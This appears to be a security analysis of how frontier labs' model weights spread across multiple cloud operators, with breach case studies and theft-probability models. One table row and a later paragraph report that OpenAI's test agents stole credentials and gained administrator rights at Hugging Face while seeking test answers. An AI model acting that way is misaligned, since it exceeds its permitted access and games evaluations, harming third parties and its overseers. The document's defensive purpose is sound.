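OpenAI also has more than one model to distribute. Its December 2026 announcement with AWS offered approved Bedrock customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and testing security flaws. If OpenAI trained this model further from a general one, it has its own set of weights, with its own master copies and caches. Approving customers one by one limits who can use the model but doesn't change how many machines hold it.

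### Backups and deletion

Labs and operators back up important files to protect them from faults, mistakes and ransomware. They usually keep the backups in another location and may block anyone from deleting them for a fixed period. But each backup of a model is another complete copy that a thief could steal, often on a system that staff watch less closely than the machines serving users.

Deleting the main file leaves its backups in place, and the operator's storage system may take days or weeks to erase deleted data from its disks. A lab can avoid this delay by destroying the encryption key, which immediately makes every file encrypted with it unreadable. This doesn't affect weights already loaded into a chip or versions encrypted with a different key. To be sure no usable copies remain, the lab would need a record of every cache, backup and converted version, and for the operator's systems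 it would have to rely largely on the operator's word.

Customers give labs another reason to keep old weights. On 17 November 2026, less than 11 weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. But AWS has told customers that it will not retire the original from Bedrock before 8 September 2027. Unless the two companies change that date, the original weights will stay on Amazon's machines for at least a year, alongside copies of any newer models that Bedrock adds.

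The old weights lose commercial value. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). A competitor would rather steal the newer model, but the predecessor would still be very useful to someone who wants to attack computer networks. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale.

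### How many copies?

Suppose a lab serves one model on 100 megawatts, and each rack of 72 accelerators needs 150 kilowatts including cooling and holds one copy of the weights. Dividing 100,000 kilowatts by 150 gives about 670 racks, and so the same number of copies in use.

The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. Infobae estimates that a rack draws about 140 kilowatts, plus half as much again for cooling and other equipment. At 210 kilowatts per rack, the same power supports about 480 copies. A rack might also hold more than one copy. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has roughly 13 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough for several copies of a two-terabyte model. But operators need much of that space for the data the model keeps on each user's conversation, and spreading the model over more chips can make answers faster. Four copies of a smaller model might still fit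 in a rack, which would bring the total to about 2,700.

Demand has the largest effect on the number of copies. If ten times as many users make similar requests, the lab needs about ten times the power, and a gigawatt at the original ratio would hold 6,700 copies. More efficient models reduce the number. GPT-6.2 Astra produced 22 percent fewer output tokens than its predecessor on OpenAI's own test of office work, so it might need roughly 22 percent fewer machines to do the same work. OpenAI also cut its price by 20 percent, which will probably increase use.

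Suppose the lab divides the same 100 megawatts equally among five operators, one of which also trained the model. Three of them use Nvidia chips, one uses Trainium and one uses TPUs. Each keeps a master copy, a backup and caches in two regions. The table compares this with a lab that uses only Nvidia chips at the operator that trained the model.

| | One operator | Five operators |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in use | About 670 | About 670, or 133 at each |
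| Outside security perimeters | 1 | 5 |
| Versions for different chips | 1 | 3 |
| Transfers to other companies per release | 0 | 4 |
| Stored copies (masters, backups, regional caches) | 4 | 20 |

The number of copies in use would rise slightly, since each operator needs spare machines for busy periods and failures, and five small reserves add up to more than one shared reserve. Different chips also handle different numbers of requests for the same power, but neither effect comes close to multiplying the copies by five.

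A thief who controls one operator's administrative systems needs only one copy, so the other 132 there are of no further use to him. The copies share administrators and much of their software, so most of the defences he beat to reach one also protected the rest. If demand doubled and the lab stayed with one operator, it would have 1,340 copies but still one outside perimeter. Moving half the original load to a second company would keep the total at 670 copies but give attackers another set of administrators, buildings and software to try.

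The number of copies still affects some attacks. More racks mean more hardware for technicians to repair, more discarded disks and, eventually, more buildings to guard. A spy who needs physical access has more places to try in a fleet of 6,700 racks than in one of 670. The number of perimeters matters more for attacks on software and logins, because one intrusion can expose every machine the operator controls.

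### A version for each type of chip

The master copy usually cannot run efficiently on every operator's hardware, so engineers first divide it into pieces that fit the memory and connections of a particular chip. They often also compress it by storing each weight in fewer bits. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software groups the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale that sets the size of its values. For a model with one trillion weights, the main file shrinks from two terabytes at 16 bits to one terabyte at eight bits and about half a terabyte at four.

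Rounding loses some detail, so the lab has to test each version and may compress the model by different amounts for different chips. Compression also helps a thief, because a four-bit version takes about a quarter as long to copy as the original. If the lab considers that version good enough for paying customers, it is probably good enough for the thief too.

OpenAI and Anthropic use, or have ordered, five main types of chip, each with its own programming tools.

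| Chip | Main programming tools | Who runs it for the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | CUDA | Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave, AWS, Lambda, Nscale and others |
| Google TPUs | XLA and JAX | Google Cloud; Anthropic also leases TPUs through Broadcom |
| Amazon Trainium | Neuron | AWS |
| AMD GPUs | ROCm | TensorWave, for OpenAI, from 2027 |
| Cerebras chips | Cerebras's own compiler | Cerebras, for OpenAI |

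Cerebras differs most from the others. It builds each chip from almost an entire silicon wafer and keeps the weights in memory on the chip, so a very large model has to spread across dozens of chips. OpenAI may add more types of chip. *OpenAI's $122B push for AI infrastructure*, an article on a news aggregator site, lists Trainium and a chip OpenAI is developing with Broadcom among OpenAI's hardware sources, though the site is a weak source.

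The number of versions a lab needs depends on the types of chips it uses, not the number of operators. Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave can all use a similar Nvidia version. But Nellis, a Reuters reporter, wrote in October 2026 that Oracle would add Google's TPUs and chips from Cerebras and SambaNova to its Nvidia machines. A lab that used all four types of chip at Oracle would need four versions inside one company's perimeter. Each would have its own conversion job, which reads the whole model unencrypted, and its own files to protect and eventually delete.

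The differences between versions might give the lab some protection. A thief who steals weights arranged for Trainium cannot run them directly on Nvidia chips. He would have to work out how the file is organised, reassemble the pieces and convert them. He could not undo the rounding, but the converted weights should still work. These obstacles could defeat a careless criminal. They would probably only delay an intelligence service with experienced engineers, which could look for the Nvidia version instead if the lab also uses Nvidia machines.

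### The code that runs the model

Running the weights requires inference code, the software that performs the model's calculations. Good inference code processes many users' requests at once, reuses earlier results and minimizes the time chips spend waiting for data from one another. It contains the model's architecture and some of the lab's most valuable engineering methods.

Much of this code works well only on one type of chip. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that Astra Ultrafast, a faster mode of OpenAI's model, produces tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. The post appeared on Nvidia's own blog, so the number is marketing, but the explanation is useful. OpenAI tuned its inference software for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, partly by having its own models write small high-speed programs called kernels. To get the same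 speed on TPUs or Trainium, its engineers would have to rewrite and retest much of that code.

Each rewrite gives more people a reason to see how the model works. A chip company's engineers may help find out why a calculation runs slowly, and an operator's staff may need to diagnose crashes. In a cloud-run model service, the operator may run the model on its own software. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) attributes the service's speed and security to Amazon's Bedrock inference engine. That engine must perform the calculations Astra's architecture requires. AWS does not explain whether its engineers wrote the code for those calculations or OpenAI supplied it as a finished program, and the answer determines how much Amazon's staff can learn about the model.

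*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines the theft of such knowledge and extends the five security levels to techniques and design knowledge. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. Stolen techniques could therefore help a rival build its next model, whereas stolen weights mainly give it a copy of the current one.

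These techniques are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that fewer people and machines hold all of it, and dividing it more strictly at each higher level. Porting a model to five types of chip tends to spread the knowledge to more people and machines.

A lab can limit the damage by sending operators a compiled program, which is hard for people to read, instead of the original code. Skilled attackers can still recover some of the methods from it. Operators that only serve the model also do not need the lab's training code, data or notes on failed experiments, so they can learn a great deal about how the model runs but much less about how the lab made it.

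## Credentials, administrative systems and staff at each operator

To run a model on an operator's machines, a lab needs accounts, permissions and keys there. A thief who steals the right credentials can request the weights just as the lab does. A lab with five operators needs five sets, because an account at CoreWeave gives no access to AWS. Each operator also has its own administrators, equipment and contractors, which the lab doesn't control and often can't see.

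### The secrets a lab needs

| Secret | What it is for | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | Engineers use it to set up machines and decide who has access to what | Give himself any other permission in the lab's account |
| Service identity | Lets a program, such as the one that loads the weights, prove what it is to other systems | Read whatever the program can read |
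| Storage permission | Lets an account or program open the weights files | Copy the files, and read them if the account can also use the key |
| Encryption key | Decrypts the weights files | Nothing until he has a copy of the files |
| Deployment pipeline credentials | Let the lab's release system send new code and models to the operator | Run his own code on machines that hold the weights |

Servers usually load model weights using a service identity rather than a password typed by an engineer. When a server starts up, the storage system checks that its identity may read the weights, and the key system lets it decrypt them. With hundreds of copies of a model in use, the logs contain many legitimate reads of the complete file, so a thief's download under the same identity could look like a server starting up.

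Suppose a lab gives ten engineers administrator accounts and creates 40 service identities at each operator. It has 50 credentials to protect with one operator and 250 with five, plus those it uses to send weights between operators. The same ten engineers probably hold the administrator accounts at every operator, so an attacker still has only ten people to trick, but each of them can now access all five.

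The lab can reduce the number of credentials that expose the weights. RAND noted that most uses of a model do not require free access to the complete file, so researchers can often work through an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it. The servers that load the model still need to read the whole file.

Engineers also paste secrets into scripts or save them as environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. In guidance on the Oracle breach, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) warned that secrets embedded in scripts and automation are hard to find and can give an intruder long-term access. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI development and hosting platforms that reported incidents in October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In many of these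 incidents, attackers searched environment variables for keys to AI models. Wiz found no single flaw or group behind all the incidents.

### One login for every operator

Companies commonly manage this many accounts with single sign-on. An engineer logs in once to a central identity service, often with a password and a physical security key. When she opens an operator's control plane, the identity service sends a signed message confirming who she is, and the operator lets her in. CoreWeave supports single sign-on for its console and for customers' clusters, using identity services such as Okta.

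Single sign-on makes a lab safer by letting it require a strong login everywhere and close one account instead of five when an employee leaves. But every operator has to trust the identity service, so an attacker who takes it over can send all five a signed message claiming to be any engineer. That single intrusion gets him past five security perimeters, even if every operator's own defences are working properly.

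A central deployment pipeline creates a similar risk. If one release system can install software at all five operators, an attacker who controls it can put the same malicious program on every machine that serves the model. Instead, the lab can have each operator's machines fetch new releases and check a signature before installing them. The pipeline then needs no logins at the operators, but the lab has to guard the signing key just as carefully.

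One stolen key can also lead to others. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. After hackers broke into Fireworks in October 2026, one of them obtained Cursor's key, found more credentials in the exposed data and used them to publish a malicious extension, according to Inc. Russia. Cursor blocked the last activity on 1 November.

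A lab that keeps its logins separate avoids some of this, but it has more work to do and more ways to make mistakes. Every engineer needs an account at each operator, and the lab has to close all of them when the engineer leaves. If staff reuse passwords, the accounts are no longer really separate. After a break-in, investigators have to search five sets of logs and replace the secrets at every operator the intruder may have reached. Missing some can allow another attack. Zeabur, a small cloud platform, had a breach in August 2026 and another in October that exposed more than 3.2 million environment-variable records. The company, which is now closing, believes credentials stolen in August may have made the October attack possible, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026).

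A lab can also combine the two approaches. Most staff can use the central login for ordinary work, while the few accounts that can read weights, or change who can read them, use separate credentials at each operator. An attacker who took over the central service could still do a lot of damage but would need further break-ins to reach the weights.

### What the operator controls

A lab can reorganise its own logins without changing what the operator can do. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* follows the usual split for rented capacity, in which customers are responsible for their own software and data and CoreWeave runs the underlying infrastructure.

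The operator's control plane serves all its customers. Administrators with enough privileges could change which machines can reach a lab's storage, or create a new credential. An attacker with those privileges does not need the lab's passwords.

Servers also contain small computers that the operator uses to manage them remotely. A baseboard management controller can restart a server or reinstall its software even when the main system is off. Many AI servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. CoreWeave puts one in each of its bare-metal servers (physical machines that customers use without the operator's virtualisation software). The DPUs start the servers over the network and enforce the firewall rules that keep customers apart.

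In its design for high-security clusters, NVIDIA treats the server as untrusted and has the operator manage the DPU over a separate network. This protects the operator and its other customers from whoever is using the server, but it doesn't protect the lab from the operator. A badly configured DPU can also expose one customer to another. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, explain that changes to the DPU's software survive when an operator wipes the server, so tampering by one customer could affect the next. In their tests, they found at least one machine with an open link between the server and the DPU, which a properly configured cluster should not have.

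Frontier labs generally rent bare metal and give the operator read-only access, according to Nanos and colleagues. This prevents the operator's staff from changing the lab's systems, but a thief with that access could still copy the weights unless the lab excludes them from what the operator can read.

Some people need physical access as well. CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance* describes guards at every site, biometric entry for data center employees, background checks on visitors, and escorts for guests and vendors. These measures are sensible against strangers but do less to stop an authorised technician who has a reason to open a server and remove a failed part.

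Some operators also rent space in other companies' buildings. A CoreWeave job advert, copied on a recruitment site, is for a security specialist who would work with "collocation partners", the landlords of shared data centers, to enforce CoreWeave's policy. Operators may also share contractors. A senior executive at Salute, which supplies guards, security technology and other services, says it serves 80 percent of data center operators worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). If that is roughly right, a lab that uses five operators may have the same contractor at several of them. An attacker who corrupted that contractor might reach more than one operator's security perimeter.

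More than half of the data center professionals in a 2026 industry survey named human threats, inside or outside the organisation, as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure, Bloomberg Government reports. The US had no security rules specific to data centers in April 2026, so data center owners largely set the requirements. A lab that wants stricter vetting of repair staff or landlords has to negotiate it in each contract. It also has to decide whether to treat these people as insiders, since that classification is disputed.

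### What happened in actual breaches

No public case shows an attacker stealing a leading lab's weights from a cloud operator, but several show how attackers get in, how far they reach and how long they can stay.

| Case | Cause | Reach | Time to detection | Would it have exposed stored weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Stolen signing key, plus a flaw in checking logins | Email of 22 organisations and over 500 people | At least six weeks for some mailboxes | Not as far as anyone has shown |
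| Oracle, 2025 | Intruder in an old system; method unconfirmed | Login data; the hacker claimed 6 million records | Unknown | Only through a stolen login that still worked |
| Nvidia container software, 2025 | Isolation flaw | About 37 percent of cloud environments potentially vulnerable | Researchers found the flaw | Yes, on machines that several customers share |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's test agents stole credentials | Administrator rights on several clusters | About four days | Probably, for private models on those clusters |
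| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Breach at its cloud provider | Tens of thousands of files | Within a day | Yes, and some weights were exposed |
| Nvidia Brev, October 2026 | Unknown | Access keys for customers' machines | Activity spanned 16 days | Yes, if a stolen key opened a machine that held them |
| Rackspace Spot, November 2026 | Stolen login | Secrets in several customers' clusters | One day | Only if those secrets unlocked weights storage |

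An operator's login system uses a signing key to stamp the digital passes, called tokens, that it gives to users. In 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to make its own tokens. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. It was a key for personal accounts, but a software flaw made it work for business email as well. Microsoft pursued 46 theories of how the group got the key, but had not established the answer when the Board finished its review because it lacked the necessary logs.

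The US State Department had paid extra for detailed logs, which let it notice the intrusion before Microsoft did. The hackers had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the department alone.

The hackers forged tokens, which skip the login, so stronger passwords would not have stopped them. They read email, and the Board's review does not show that the key opened files in Azure storage. But Wiz concluded that the key could sign tokens for many more types of application than Microsoft had first reported. With a similar key that worked for storage, an attacker could have read a lab's weights without breaking into the lab's own systems.

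The Oracle breach came to light on 20 March 2025, when a hacker offered the data for sale. Oracle at first appeared to deny any breach of its systems, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Issues Guidance After Oracle Cloud Hack*. The Record reports that the hacker claimed 6 million records affecting more than 140,000 customers, and that security firms which examined the data found encrypted passwords and key files. Oracle later told some clients that the intruder had entered a legacy system unused for eight years, so the stolen logins posed little risk. But some of those logins dated from 2024, according to Singh (2025) in *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*. CISA called the scope unconfirmed. To steal model weights, a thief would have needed a working login from an account with access to them, and would have had to get past any second login step.

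The Nvidia flaw affected containers, packages that let programs from several customers run separately on one machine. Wiz found in 2025 that a malicious container could break out and take full control of the machine. An attacker could then steal the models of other customers on the same hardware, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Wiz estimated that about 37 percent of more than 100,000 cloud environments could be vulnerable, according to SC Media. Nvidia fixed the flaw, but Nanos and colleagues still found it at several providers a year later. A lab that rents whole machines is much less exposed, since no other customer's container runs beside its model.

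In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The attack began on 9 July, according to Nanos and colleagues. The agents took credentials from a program that processed uploaded datasets, and by 11 July they had administrator rights on several clusters. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on 13 July. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, but a thief with the same rights could probably have copied private models.

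Fireworks AI is the most relevant case because it hosts other companies' models, as a lab's operators do, and because the attackers reached model weights. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to read customers' secrets. On 23 October hackers breached a separate cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to get into its development systems, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

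The exposed data included billing records and, for a few customers, secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Fireworks found the intrusion the same day, 24 October. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the number of files in the tens of thousands. Uber had to notify nearly 150,000 drivers, Inc. Russia reports. At Notion, which makes office software, attackers read chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of workspaces, according to Arghire (2026) in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

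Fireworks blamed a financially motivated criminal group, which was apparently looking for model access to resell. The weights may have been incidental. Microsoft plans to offer its in-house models through Fireworks, but the published accounts don't suggest that the attackers reached any of them. The case still shows that attackers can get in through an operator's supplier, and a lab may not know who that supplier is.

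Nvidia's Brev, a service for renting GPU machines, replaced the access keys it had set up for customers after finding unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that Nvidia found no evidence of misuse but did not explain how the attackers got in. At Rackspace Spot, a low-cost cloud service, an intruder with stolen logins could read any secret in the affected customers' clusters. Rackspace learned of the intrusion a day later from a customer, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026).

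Finding an intruder within a day is fast by the standards of these cases, but it may be too slow to prevent the theft of weights, which a thief with a fast connection could copy in less than half an hour.

Some stolen keys give access to a model without exposing its weights. In two cases that Wiz traced, thieves used companies' keys to send about 800,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock in 30 hours, and another 1.7 million in 13 hours. Infobae reports that the bill came to over $100,000 at list prices. The thieves could use the models for as long as the keys worked, but a customer's key to a model service does not normally give access to the weight files.

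### Large clouds and GPU specialists

GPU specialists such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, often called neoclouds, are hard to compare with large clouds such as AWS and Google. This is because most of the detailed evidence about large clouds comes from official inquiries and the companies themselves, while much of what is known about neoclouds comes from one research firm's tests.

The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed the major US clouds and found that, as of 2024, others had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google recorded many of its tokens in a database when it issued them, so it could reject one it had never issued. AWS gave each user or role separate keys and signed each request for one specific action. Oracle required each customer to have its own pair of keys. The 2025 Oracle breach came through an old system, which shows that good design in the main cloud doesn't help much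 if the company leaves older systems running.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. They found management networks that customers could reach and network settings that revealed other customers' machines. In one case, the settings revealed 532 machine names and connection points. At one provider, a monitoring tool used a credential that gave access to the logs of every customer, including banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. At another, one of the provider's infrastructure keys gave full control of every machine in the cluster. The last finding is the most worrying for a lab that rents whole machines, because anyone who stole the key could read weights from memory.

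The providers fixed the problems. Nanos and colleagues didn't name most of the providers, so their findings don't show that a supplier of OpenAI or Anthropic had the worst problems. Large labs can also demand better arrangements than an ordinary customer gets. SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies and rates them, so it has a commercial interest.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, also wrote in a post on X that "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity", according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*. The post was a general warning and gave no evidence about particular companies.

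CoreWeave's own documents are more reassuring. They describe separate network zones for its control plane, role-based access for staff, and DPUs that isolate customers from each other. CoreWeave also claims that customers' workloads stay isolated from its operational functions. Its bare-metal and cluster services have a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such an audit is useful evidence of good routine practice, but it doesn't test whether the controls would withstand an attack by a capable state.

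CoreWeave also runs customers' software directly on physical servers, while Crusoe and Nebius use virtual machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*. Virtual machines add a barrier between customers. In several tests by Nanos and colleagues, that barrier limited how far they could get after escaping a container. A lab that has each machine to itself needs the barrier less, and without virtual machines, one fewer layer of the operator's software runs beneath the weights.

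Large clouds don't always do better than smaller ones on routine maintenance. Azure's Nvidia driver was below the recommended minimum version in the environments that Nanos and colleagues tested. But the large clouds have better-established ways for outsiders to report security flaws. AWS, Azure, Google and Oracle publish rules for outside researchers looking for them, and Azure and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud that paid for reports, the AI hardware rental company Together AI.

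Public records of flaws are a poor guide to which operator is safer. Cloud companies do not always disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. One neocloud's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a finding about visible machines on its network. On the available evidence, the large clouds probably have stronger defences on average, but they run older and more complicated systems and attract more attackers. A lab has to judge each operator separately, preferably by running its own tests.

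### Two people and a time limit

Multi-party authorization requires at least two people to agree before anyone gets sensitive access. For example, an engineer who needs to repair a server that holds weights files a request naming the server, the reason and the time she needs. A colleague checks and approves it, and the system gives her a credential that expires after an hour. The log records both names. Someone who steals her password the next day cannot use it to reach anything sensitive, because she has no standing access.

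Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended requiring a second person's approval for access to all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. It said that Anthropic was putting these controls in place and argued that even small labs could do the same. The approach is good at stopping one corrupt employee, or an outsider who has tricked an employee. It works less well if colleagues approve requests without reading them. Programs that load weights all day cannot wait for a human, so the lab has to require two approvals for changes to their code and permissions instead. An approval rule at the lab also would not have stopped the hackers who forged Microsoft's tokens, because they never asked for access.

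With several operators, the lab has to enforce its approval rule in several different systems. One operator might require two approvals to open a weights file, while another requires them only to log in to a machine, so a single engineer could still change the storage permissions. A third might let one administrator bypass approval in an emergency and keep that access for a day. An attacker who has taken over one engineer's account would choose the operator with the weakest rule. If the same engineer asks for access at four operators within an hour, each reviewer may also see only one reasonable request and miss the pattern.

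A lab could put its own approval system in front of all its operators, so that the rules and logs are the same everywhere. But that system would have the same weakness as a central login, because an attacker who controlled it could approve his own requests at every operator. The lab could limit the damage by having each operator check one of the two approvals with a key that the central system does not hold.

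The operator's staff also follow their own company's approval process, not the lab's rules. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log every access to customers' data, including access by their own staff, and keep the logs available to customers free of charge for at least six months. CoreWeave says its audit logs can flow into the security tools its customers already use. A lab would need logs like these from every operator, detailed enough to show who opened a weights file and who approved the access.

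## How the chance of theft changes with the number of operators

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a lab keeps a model secret only if every operator that holds it does. Suppose n operators hold the same model, and operator i has a chance pᵢ of losing it to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, meaning that a theft at one operator makes a theft at another no more or less likely, the chance that at least one operator loses the weights is

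P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one operator gets through the year without a theft. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that no operator has a theft. If even one does, the lab's weights are stolen.

If each of five operators has a 2 percent chance of theft, the chance that all five are safe is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 0.904, which leaves about a 9.6 percent chance of at least one theft. The 2 percent is only an illustration, because too few thefts are known to estimate a real rate.

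One weak operator changes the result a great deal, as the table shows.

| Who holds the weights | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One operator at 2% | 2.0% |
| Five operators at 2% | 9.6% |
| Four operators at 2%, one at 10% | 17.0% |
| Four operators at 1%, one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Four operators at 2%, after the lab drops the weak one | 7.8% |

If the lab halves the risk at each of its four good operators, the total chance of theft falls only from 17.0 to 13.5 percent. Bringing the weak operator up to the standard of the others instead lowers the total to 9.6 percent, and dropping that operator lowers it to 7.8 percent.

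The risk also builds up over time. A lab that always has a leading model at five operators, each with a 2 percent chance of theft a year, has about a 40 percent chance of having a model stolen within five years.

### Shared causes

Operators are not fully independent. Several of them may use the same chips with the same firmware, and the lab's engineers may reach all of them through one login. Let s be the chance that a shared cause exposes the weights everywhere, and qᵢ the chance that operator i loses them through a failure of its own. The formula becomes

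P = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − qₙ)

If shared causes account for 1.5 percentage points of each operator's 2 percent chance of theft, each operator's own failures account for about 0.5 points. With five operators, the total chance is then roughly 1.5 + 5 × 0.5, or 4.0 percent.

| Shared part of each operator's 2% | One operator | Five operators | Ten operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
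| 1.5 points | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| All of it | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The top row probably overstates the effect of adding operators, because some of the risk comes from the lab itself. The Indian Express reports that on 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge concerns eavesdropping rather than weights, but an employee with access to the weights could steal them whether the lab had one operator or five. Five people familiar with the matter also said employees had warned that OpenAI's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about its technology. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of the story's sources. If that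 work succeeds, it should lower the risk at every operator.

A supplier can also be a shared cause, as Fireworks AI was for Uber, Cursor and Notion. If a lab's five operators all relied on one supplier, a single intrusion there could put all five at risk.

The bottom row is wrong in the opposite direction because it treats five companies as if they had the same administrators, buildings and old systems. A signing key stolen from Microsoft, for example, gave nobody access to Oracle. Even a flaw in shared firmware may not expose every operator, because some will install the fix before an attacker reaches them.

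Shared weaknesses lower the chance of theft in the table only because it holds each operator's total risk at 2 percent, so more shared risk means less separate risk. In practice, a lab may add a shared weakness on top of the existing ones. If a new central login adds a 1 percent chance of exposing everything and the operators' separate risks stay the same, the chance of theft with five independent operators rises from 9.6 to 10.5 percent.

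The balance between shared and separate risk affects where a lab should spend its effort. In the 1.5-point example, shared causes account for most of the risk with one or two operators, about half with three, and less than half with five. With five operators, halving the shared risk lowers the total from 4.0 to 3.2 percent, while halving the separate risk lowers it to 2.7 percent. But the lab can fix its own login, whereas it would have to persuade five companies to reduce the separate risk.

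### Attackers who choose their target

A spy chooses which operator to attack and can learn a lot about it first, but these formulas treat theft as a chance event that could happen at any of them. Nanos and colleagues found serious flaws at cloud providers by testing rented machines, and an intelligence service could rent some too.

The next table gives the chance that an attempted theft succeeds. The attacker has a 10 percent chance of beating a good operator and a 30 percent chance of beating a weak one.

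| What the attacker does | One good operator | Five good operators | Four good, one weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only the weakest | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Attacks each once, and nobody raises an alarm | 10% | 41% | 54% |
| Attacks each once, weakest first, and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign | 10% | 18% | 36% |

If a thief has only one attempt, adding four operators as secure as the first doesn't increase the risk, but adding a single weak one triples it. An attacker who can try every operator in secret gains much more from the extra ones. The table understates the risk for a lab with one operator, because an attacker who fails there can try again. But a second attempt would meet many of the same defences, whereas another operator has different staff and makes different mistakes.

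An alarm can stop the campaign only if someone notices the failed attack and warns the lab, and the lab gets the other operators to act before the attacker reaches them. The Fireworks case suggests that this process is slow. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials at Uber, and Uber's alerts never went off. According to Greig, Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, nine days after the second of the two intrusions, and learned only on 6 November that attackers might have reached its customers' data. Those delays would give an attacker time to try several other operators.

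The effect of extra operators also depends on how strong the attacker is. An attacker with a 0.1 percent chance at each operator has about a 0.5 percent chance against five, if the attempts are independent and nobody stops them. An attacker with a 90 percent chance at each would almost certainly succeed against five, but would probably succeed against just one. The increase in percentage points is largest for an attacker with about a one in three chance at each operator, whose overall chance rises from 33 to 87 percent.

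If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right about capable states, cutting the number of operators helps mainly against weaker attackers. It would help more against states if each operator could stop most, but not all, of their attempts.

### The security case for several operators

An attacker can steal the weights by breaching any one operator but has to stop all of them to shut the lab down. If each of five operators has an independent 2 percent chance of cutting the lab off in a given year, the chance that all five do so in the same year is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about three in a billion. That figure is far too low, because shared causes dominate here as well. If 1.5 percentage points of each operator's 2 percent come from causes that would affect all five, the chance of losing all five is at least 1.5 percent. Shared causes therefore reduce both the benefit of having several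 operators and the added risk of theft.

Spreading compute still makes a lab less dependent on any one operator. An operator that runs all of a lab's machines can threaten to switch them off, or a government can order it to. With five operators, a shutdown by one would affect only part of the lab's capacity, though moving the work elsewhere could take months when machines are scarce.

Using several operators also gives some protection against sabotage. If a corrupt administrator alters the weights on one operator's machines so that the model behaves badly in certain cases, the lab can compare the files with those at another operator and restore a clean version. But the lab could do the same with its own backup, without giving the weights to another company. Extra operators do little to protect a training run, which may take place on a single campus.

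A lab with alternatives can also demand better security, such as stricter access rules, before signing a contract, and leave if it isn't satisfied. An operator that wants the business has a reason to agree. But dividing the work makes the lab a less important customer to each operator. A lab that gives one operator all its work might get its own building, networks and vetted staff, and its security team would have only one company to inspect.

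OpenAI has stopped using a supplier over security, though not one that runs its models. Mixpanel, an analytics company, discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had broken into its systems and exported data on OpenAI's API users. It gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords or API keys. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*.

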